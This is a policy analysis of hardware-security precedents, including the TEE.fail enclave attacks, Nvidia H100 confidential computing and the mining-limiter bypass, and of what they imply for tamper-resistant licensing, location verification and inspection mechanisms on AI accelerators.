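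On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key used to certify a processor's attestations and could use it to sign a statement that any computer was a genuine, protected Intel server. The processor they took it from was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust rating. CyberLink could have blocked the attack on PowerDVD by refusing unpatched machines, but the same check would not have stopped TEE.fail. According to the Ritual post, one forged attestation described the machine's software with meaningless values, and Intel's verification still rated it as up to date.

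The result against AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature AMD added to block an earlier kind of attack. They do not claim to have obtained AMD's attestation keys.

Several blockchain projects depended on these enclaves to keep users' secrets from the computers' operators. TEE.fail obtained the master key of Secret Network, whose key had already leaked through SGX in 2022. It also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, could trade ahead of other users without being detected. The BuilderNet demonstration used a copy that was not in live service, according to the Ritual post.

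### "Out of scope"

Intel responded that the new research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Both companies had documented this limit before the attacks, assuming that servers are kept in guarded buildings. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that a cloud company's data centre gives real protection against attackers who would have to install a device in the machine.

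The blockchain projects had used the chips in a way that the makers' assumption ruled out, since anyone could join many of these networks with a server at home. Chuang and colleagues criticize both that mismatch and the chips themselves. Intel gave SGX weaker memory encryption on server processors than on desktop ones, while raising the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. As a result, Intel's older desktop chips were better protected against someone tapping the memory than its newer and far more expensive server chips.

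Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption with a microcode update, because the weakness is in the circuitry. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, still describes a hardware change as necessary. Current remedies are meant to establish where a server is and who controls it. Some blockchain projects check that a processor is in a known cloud data centre or on a list of approved chips. Intel has also published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it had not come out when the Ritual post was published.

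These remedies replace trust in the chip with trust in the operator. They help a lot if the customer trusts Google more than an anonymous stranger, but not if the operator's own conduct is in question.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which date from March 2021. The attack obtained the secret seed for the chip's attestation key. AMD's design gives a chip a new key when its firmware changes, but someone who holds the seed can presumably work out the new key too. AMD could treat TEE.fail as outside its security promises because they excluded physical attacks, but that exclusion doesn't cover a software attack.

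### What data-centre GPUs protect, and from whom

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, describes four generations of security features in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The V100 checked that its firmware was authentic, the T4 also encrypted it, and the next generation added a separate chip that reviewed the firmware. The H100 added a mode that Nvidia calls confidential computing, which protects a customer's program and data while the GPU works on them.

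Each H100 has a private key burned into fuses on the chip. Nvidia says it destroys all other copies of this key during manufacture. The GPU uses the key to certify a second key, which signs its attestations. Its start-up process accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. In confidential mode, the H100 encrypts its traffic with the processor, disables a debugging connection, and turns off performance counters that might reveal what a program is doing. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list support for the mode on the H100, H200 and newer B200, and on the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for sale to China under US export rules.

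*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory, which is in the same package as the processor, or the NVLink connections between GPUs. Nvidia added both kinds of encryption in the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia engineers wrote in ACM Queue that they had asked for the confidential features late in the H100's development, which may be one reason it lacks this encryption.

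In its white paper, Nvidia treats the host as the main threat, meaning the company that runs the server and might read or change a customer's data. Nvidia also aims to prevent "basic physical attacks", so that devices attached to the memory or to the connection with the processor do not leak data or code. It puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

Nvidia could not meet the goal for memory by itself. A protected GPU works with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and the white paper leaves the encryption of that machine's memory to the processor's maker. But Intel and AMD exclude attacks on the memory by someone with physical access from their threat models. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study, describes Nvidia's threat model as inheriting the processors' assumptions. The customer therefore gets only the weaker of the two guarantees,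 however well the GPU is protected.

To verify such a system, a customer checks two signed statements, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's statement and present a GPU statement from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's checks while running AI workloads, including the software behind a chatbot, with no protection. They did not extract a key from any GPU.

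Researchers still leave out physical attacks when they build on this hardware. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about AI models that run on an H100 and an Intel processor, came out about three months after TEE.fail but does not cover attacks on the memory connections or the physical swapping of GPUs.

A second limit matters more for anyone who wants to control what the owner does. Confidential mode protects a customer from the host, but the white paper describes how the server's administrator can switch it on or off for each GPU. An owner who wants to use his own H100 for something forbidden can therefore turn the mode off instead of breaking it.

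The H100 also has counters that record how much computation it has done, and some proposals would use them to meter use of the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), citing an analysis by the research organisation RAND, notes that firmware can access these counters and that Nvidia designed them for debugging. The paper rates them the weakest of three designs for metering a chip whose owner is hostile. Nothing in Nvidia's white paper suggests that the company built the chip to keep a count its owner couldn't alter in a laboratory.

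No one is publicly known to have extracted the key fused into an Nvidia H100, which has been on sale since 2022. So far this is weak evidence of how long the key will stay secret, since few independent researchers can afford to destroy such expensive chips. Nvidia has made mistakes in start-up code before, as with the Tegra X1 chip in the Nintendo Switch.

### How close these cases come to AI accelerators

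The mining limiter is the closest match for a rule about what a chip may compute. As with a console, each owner had to unlock his own card, but NiceHash made this a class break by putting the method into a program that people could download. The owners were also running a business and could calculate exactly how much money the limiter cost them.

But Nvidia had already been paid for a card when its owner unlocked it and lost little as a result, so it had only a modest reason to make the mining limiter strong. Miners were also numerous and mostly anonymous, whereas large AI developers are few, easy to identify, and dependent on Nvidia for support and their next order, so Nvidia can punish them in ways it could not punish miners. They also have far more money than miners did. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say that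 mechanisms on AI chips may have to withstand attackers as capable as a state. They add that some customers have already bought gaming GPUs in bulk and linked them together for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service.

The server enclaves are a closer precedent for a different reason. They already provide attestation in data centres, and attestation is the obvious way for an AI chip to report its location or workload to someone far away. They may be weaker than a dedicated design would be, because Intel and AMD never tried to stop an owner with a soldering iron, whereas IBM built the 4758 to do so. The stolen Intel key belonged to one processor, so a verifier who kept track of individual chips might notice a thousand servers using it. That check would not have worked on the original Xbox, because every console contained the same key.

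Nvidia's later *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against building controls into chips. It says that kill switches and built-in backdoors "create single points of failure", and accepts only optional software features that the user controls. The mining limiter was neither optional nor under the user's control. Nvidia could fairly reply that it announced the limiter and that nobody could trigger it remotely, but it did sell several chip models that withheld computing power from their buyers.

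### The three dates

For the server processors, the table counts only the physical attacks, not the earlier software flaws that the makers patched.

| | Mining limiter (RTX 3060) | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon | TDX on 5th-generation Xeon | SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retail sale | 25 February 2021 | April 2021 | December 2023 | October 2024 |
| First public demonstration | 15 March 2021, 18 days | 30 September 2025, about 4 years 5 months | 28 October 2025, 1 year 10 months | 28 October 2025, just over a year |
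| First tool others could use | 15 March 2021 (leaked driver); August 2021 (NBMiner, partial) | no ready-made kit known | no ready-made kit known | no ready-made kit known |
| First break the maker could not undo | March 2021 for early cards used with the leaked driver; 7 May 2022 for restricted cards in general, 14 months | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 |

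## What do these records predict for tamper resistance on AI accelerators?

Nvidia's mining limiter slowed one kind of calculation on cards that people had already bought. Proposals for AI accelerators go further. Some would make a chip stop unless an outside authority kept renewing its permission to run, and others would make it produce evidence of how its owner had used it. Very little of this hardware exists. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms in April 2026 and placed on-chip metering, off-switches and enclosed verification hardware among the ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

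### What the proposals would put in the chip

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes operating licences for AI chips. A security module would block the chip unless its firmware and licence were both current, and the manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence at intervals. If investigators found that a chip had been smuggled, its licence could be left to lapse. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A licence can also limit usage by covering a fixed amount of computation. With verification, by contrast, the chip only signs statements about its work, such as how much computation a training run used, and people decide how to respond.

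*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check over the whole chip. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, through the chip's owner, to an authoriser, who signs it and returns the signature as a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into the circuit and, if it is valid, raises its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working. An owner can't reuse an old licence, because it matches only the number it was issued for.

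The chip has to receive permission to run because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks this leaves little room for the protection against side channels and fault injection that designers would add to each block.

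Petrie's design stores only a public key on the chip, so an attacker who reads it out learns nothing useful. This avoids the mistake that broke HDCP 1 and the first Xbox, which kept secret keys in the device. But the matching private key still exists somewhere, and whoever steals it can license every chip that trusts it. The authoriser would also have to sign trillions of licences over five years for a million chips with a thousand blocks each. The suggested signature method is ECDSA, so repeating a random number in two signatures would reveal the private key, as it did for Sony on the PlayStation 3.

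Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put the check in one very well protected auxiliary chip instead of scattering it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor", which monitors the chip, signs statements about its work and can enforce rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. This circuit is kept separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

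*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the enclosure might detect an intruder, using a mesh of fine conductors in its walls and sensors that measure changes in the mesh's resistance or capacitance. The mesh is similar to the wire membranes that protect bank security modules. The paper's options for disabling the chip include a voltage surge from charged capacitors and a layer of material that burns very hot.

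### What Congress has asked for

American legislators have asked for much less. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which also reports that the bill does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a press release from a House committee that supported the bill, describes location verification as mandatory.

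The bill's text supports the Korean account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, which defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to require one on exported chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. At the end of November the company said it would require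 some foreign cloud customers to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the measure would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The act was not yet law.

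In location tracking by "ping", a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, because signals can't travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Like SGX, the scheme still depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret from its owner.

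### Why Rohlf expects the locks to fail

Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, thinks these designs sound like DRM because they work in much the same way. He notes that the CNAS report's examples of similar technologies include Apple's Secure Enclave, the protected processor in iPhones, which the report says has largely resisted attack. He responds that anyone trying to escape export controls would invest far more than anyone has spent on jailbreaking an iPhone.

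He also warns that flaws will be harder to fix than in ordinary software, because the adversary has the device. A bypass is cheap if one memory bug lets an attacker disable the mechanism on every chip, but it could be much more expensive if the attacker has to extract a unique key from each chip with custom hardware. He therefore thinks the mechanism should make an attacker's costs grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Finally, the mechanism is useless unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because adversaries will take the easiest route to the computing power they need.

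None of the attackers in the earlier cases is known to have had a state's resources, so the records probably overstate how long the same designs would last against a government. We can't tell from them by how much.

Rohlf's point about repairs is weaker. CNAS describes a security module that would leave users "no choice but to update" their firmware, because a chip with outdated firmware would not run. Console makers couldn't force updates on owners who stayed offline.

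A licence that depends on current firmware closes that route, but only for chips that the owner has not already altered. Somebody must also be willing to enforce it, and CyberLink was unwilling to do so for unpatched PCs. A chip maker that threatened to stop a billion-dollar data centre over a flaw its operator hadn't yet fixed would face far more pressure than CyberLink did.

### A film, a cluster and a trained model

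One expert can decrypt a film for everyone, but each accelerator has to be altered separately, and a single chip is of little use for training a large model. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. Petrie and Aarne contrast this with DeepSeek's V3, which needed 2,048 H800s, a version of the chip that complied with export controls at the time. An attacker who wanted to train a similar model would have to alter thousands of chips and keep them all running reliably.

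Game consoles are therefore the better precedent. Bliss needs hours of retries on each Xbox One, but that delay would matter less in a data centre, where the owner could run the retries on thousands of chips at once.

Once trained, a model is a file that its owner can copy as easily as a film. If the mechanism is meant to prevent anyone from training a particular kind of model, one successful run defeats it, and everyone who receives the file benefits without altering a chip. A flaw that the maker fixes after three months would have been a modest loss for Sony, but it would leave enough time for a training run like DeepSeek's, which took 56 days.

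For a rule against a single training run, the important date is when the first working bypass appears, even if the maker can repair the chips afterwards. A rule meant to keep a country from building up computing power over many years can still work after a temporary failure, so the date of the first permanent break matters more. On consoles, these two events were often years apart.

The attackers will also be different. Hobbyists found many of the console flaws and published them, but few hobbyists can afford to destroy AI accelerators in the search. This may delay a public break, perhaps by a lot, but it also means a government laboratory could well break one first and keep it secret. A long period without a public break will therefore be weaker evidence that an accelerator is secure than it is for the Xbox One.

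### What it costs to alter each chip

Rohlf's requirement that the cost should grow with every chip can be written as a formula:

cost per chip = F/N + c

F is the fixed cost of developing the bypass, N is the number of chips the attacker alters, and c is the cost of altering each one. Petrie designed his off-switch to stop people from using 10,000 or more chips without permission, and the main adversary he considers is a secret non-state project with a $1 billion budget. The illustrative figures below compare a physical method that requires skilled work on every chip with a firmware flaw that the attacker can exploit by running a program.

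| Chips altered (N) | Firmware flaw: F = $5 million, c = $10 | Physical work: F = $20 million, c = $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,010 per chip | $210,000 per chip |
| 10,000 | $510 per chip | $12,000 per chip |
| 100,000 | $60 per chip | $10,200 per chip |

For 10,000 chips, exploiting the firmware flaw would cost $5.1 million and the physical method would cost $120 million. If the chips cost $30,000 each, the attacker has already spent $300 million on them. The firmware exploit would add less than 2% to that, which would deter nobody. The physical method would add 40%, which might make a commercial firm reconsider but would not stop a project with a $1 billion budget. On these assumptions, the work on each chip would have to cost about $68,000 to use up that budget.

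An attacker also won't pay more for a bypass than his alternatives cost. If he can rent computing power abroad or buy unprotected chips for less, he will do so, and stronger tamper resistance won't change the outcome. This is why Rohlf insists that every capable chip must have the mechanism.

Petrie tries to make c as large as possible. Ordinary fault injection requires an attacker to disturb one check at the right moment. With thousands of separate blocks checking at random times, he has to succeed thousands of times on the same chip. Physically editing the circuits is also difficult, because the security circuits sit beside ones the chip needs to work, so each edit risks ruining it. If each edit leaves the chip working 99.9% of the time, 37% of chips still work after 1,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, fewer than 1% do, and the attacker destroys about 150 chips for each one he unlocks.

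This arithmetic assumes that the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. If they all share a logical flaw, he needs to find it only once, and his cost changes from c to F. Petrie proposes putting several independently designed types of block on each chip. One type would use no cryptography. It would store 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence would have to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret, so he would still have to guess about 25 of the next licence's 50 bits. At one guess per second, 2²⁵ guesses take about a year.

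A thief who steals the authoriser's private key also pays almost nothing per chip if the key covers many chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that each key covers fewer chips. If stealing a key costs $5 million, the theft costs $5 per chip when the key covers a million chips and $5,000 per chip when it covers 1,000.

Nobody has built a chip with thousands of independent locks and sold it to people who wanted to open it, so there is no record of how long one would last. The design looks much stronger than a single boot ROM, but that judgment is based on calculation.

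### Who the attacker is, and whether anyone inspects the chips

CNAS classifies settings as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial according to how the owner behaves, not how rich he is. Petrie and Aarne use "covert" for an attacker who will cheat only if he can avoid detection, such as an AI company subject to domestic law. An openly adversarial owner might be a government that has decided to leave a treaty and no longer cares who knows. Smugglers hide from the authorities, but they don't need to hide tampering, because nobody will inspect the chips once they reach their destination.

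Ansari sorts attackers by resources instead. Commercial firms would mostly look for weak firmware or errors in the licensing logic. Well-funded groups outside government could carry out some physical attacks, and states could do nearly anything in a laboratory. But Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. Ansari worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. It would be on every chip in the production run, so c would be close to zero.

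Ansari may be too optimistic about physical attacks. A large state can afford to alter 10,000 chips at $10,000 each, which comes to $100 million before fixed costs. An attacker may also need to open only one chip, as TEE.fail showed, if the scheme relies on attestation by the chips themselves and the verifier doesn't track individual keys. A licensing scheme that requires altering every chip is much harder to defeat.

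For most purposes, Ansari recommends tamper evidence with inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A country could still attack its own chips, but it would leave traces that an inspector could find. CNAS likewise suggests making chips tamper-evident first and working towards tamper-proofing in later generations.

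Imperfect seals can be good enough if inspectors check a random sample of chips. Suppose a company has 10,000 sealed chips and has altered 1,000. An inspector who examines 30 at random has a 0.9³⁰ chance of missing every altered one, which is about 4%. If the inspector recognises only half of the broken seals, that chance rises to 21%. A company that has altered only 100 chips would escape detection about three-quarters of the time even if the inspector recognised every broken seal, but 100 chips are of little use for a large training run.

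The calculation holds only if the inspector can choose freely from all the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the March text of the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the audit date can move altered chips elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne add that the owner might report a few chips as lost.

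Petrie and Aarne expect the risk of whistleblowers to keep most schemes small, but they mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rewards of that size would make it harder to keep dozens of people quiet.

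Inspections can't help with smuggled chips or with a government that openly breaks an agreement. In those cases the protection has to be built into the chip, so that it stops working without a licence or destroys itself when someone opens it. The consoles and discs are the closest precedent.

### Heat, repairs and fast connections

The best evidence that an enclosure can work comes from bank security modules. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the American standard for such hardware, and nobody had publicly broken them. Even so, they think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they say the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost is c in the formula, and the argument depends on it more than on any other figure.

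It is unclear whether the same protection can be fitted to an accelerator, because accelerators produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. O'Gara and colleagues say any enclosure must let this heat out without weakening the barrier, and that adapting existing designs may take substantial work. A layer between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also contains the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, or a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

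AI chips also break down. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unplanned ones. Technicians have to replace failed parts, but a secure enclosure should ideally never be opened. Designers could put spare chips inside, or seal a whole rack instead of each chip. A larger enclosure is easier to build, but each break-in gives the attacker more chips. If opening an enclosure costs $100,000, c is $100,000 when it holds one chip and about $1,400 when it holds 72, as Nvidia's NVL72 rack does.

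Data leaving an enclosure also needs encryption, or an attacker could read or change it on the wire. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take roughly 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all the traffic to its memory about 11%, although dedicated circuits would reduce this. They guess that customers might ordinarily accept a cost increase of roughly 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. False alarms would add to the cost, and the buyer of a $30,000 accelerator is less likely than a bank to accept a device that ruins itself by mistake.

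### How long would the protection have to last?

Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor comes out. If the successor takes two years to arrive, a chip bought on launch day has to resist tampering for about 4.7 to 5.9 years. Petrie's calculations assume five years of licences.

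An estimated 50% of the eight consoles compared earlier had no permanent public break at the lower of those ages, and 38% had none at the higher. If accelerators followed the same pattern, their protection would have roughly a 50% to 62% chance of failing permanently before they became obsolete. The consoles are too few and too unlike data-centre chips to support a forecast, but they are a reason not to assume that a design will last for a chip's whole service life.

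Nvidia replaces its accelerator designs every couple of years, whereas Sony and Microsoft sold each console design for much longer, so a permanent flaw in an accelerator would affect fewer years of production if Nvidia corrected it in the next generation. Accelerators also lose value quickly, so a bypass that appears in a chip's fifth year may give its user only a few months at the forefront of AI. Older chips can still run models that somebody else has trained, however.

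The service life of accelerators also delays new protection. CNAS estimates that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add new hardware to the main accelerator designs, plus time for older chips to fall out of use, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Until then, an adversary can look for unprotected chips.

Firmware licences could arrive much sooner, and CNAS suggests trying them on exports to places where smuggling is likely. But they would rely on the security of current chips, so they are the proposal most like the console software that failed within a year or two. They might still be worth having against smugglers with little technical skill, unless someone publishes a program that removes them, as NiceHash did for the mining limiter.

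### AI systems that find flaws

AI systems that find software flaws would reduce F, the cost of discovering a bypass, and would make shared flaws more dangerous. Ansari cites research in which automated tools rediscovered flaws that people had found by hand in the enclaves of small embedded chips. Those tools used symbolic analysis, which works through a program's possible paths mathematically, so the result shows that machines can do some of this work, but not how well current AI models do it.

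Several of the console flaws, such as the Wii's faulty hash comparison and the Switch's oversized USB reply, look like mistakes that a good automated code-analysis tool would catch. Attackers with such a tool would probably have broken those consoles sooner. It would have made less difference to HDCP, whose weakness was already public.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models' hacking ability cover software and networks, not the soldering, probing and precise timing behind attacks such as Bliss and TEE.fail. Even if models improved rapidly on those tests, that would be weak evidence about c for a design that forces the attacker to work on every chip. AI models might still help a laboratory plan physical attacks or interpret measurements, but the tests don't measure that either.

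Chip makers can use the same tools before manufacture, but attackers can keep testing the code fixed in the chip with better tools for the next five years. This favours very small pieces of fixed code that engineers can prove correct. Petrie recommends such proofs for his security blocks, and Petrie and Aarne report that some of the security code on Nvidia's control processors already appears to have been proved correct.

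Makers can repair updatable firmware more easily, but the repair has to arrive in time. PC manufacturers took a median of 52 days to post fixes for SGX flaws, almost as long as DeepSeek's training run.
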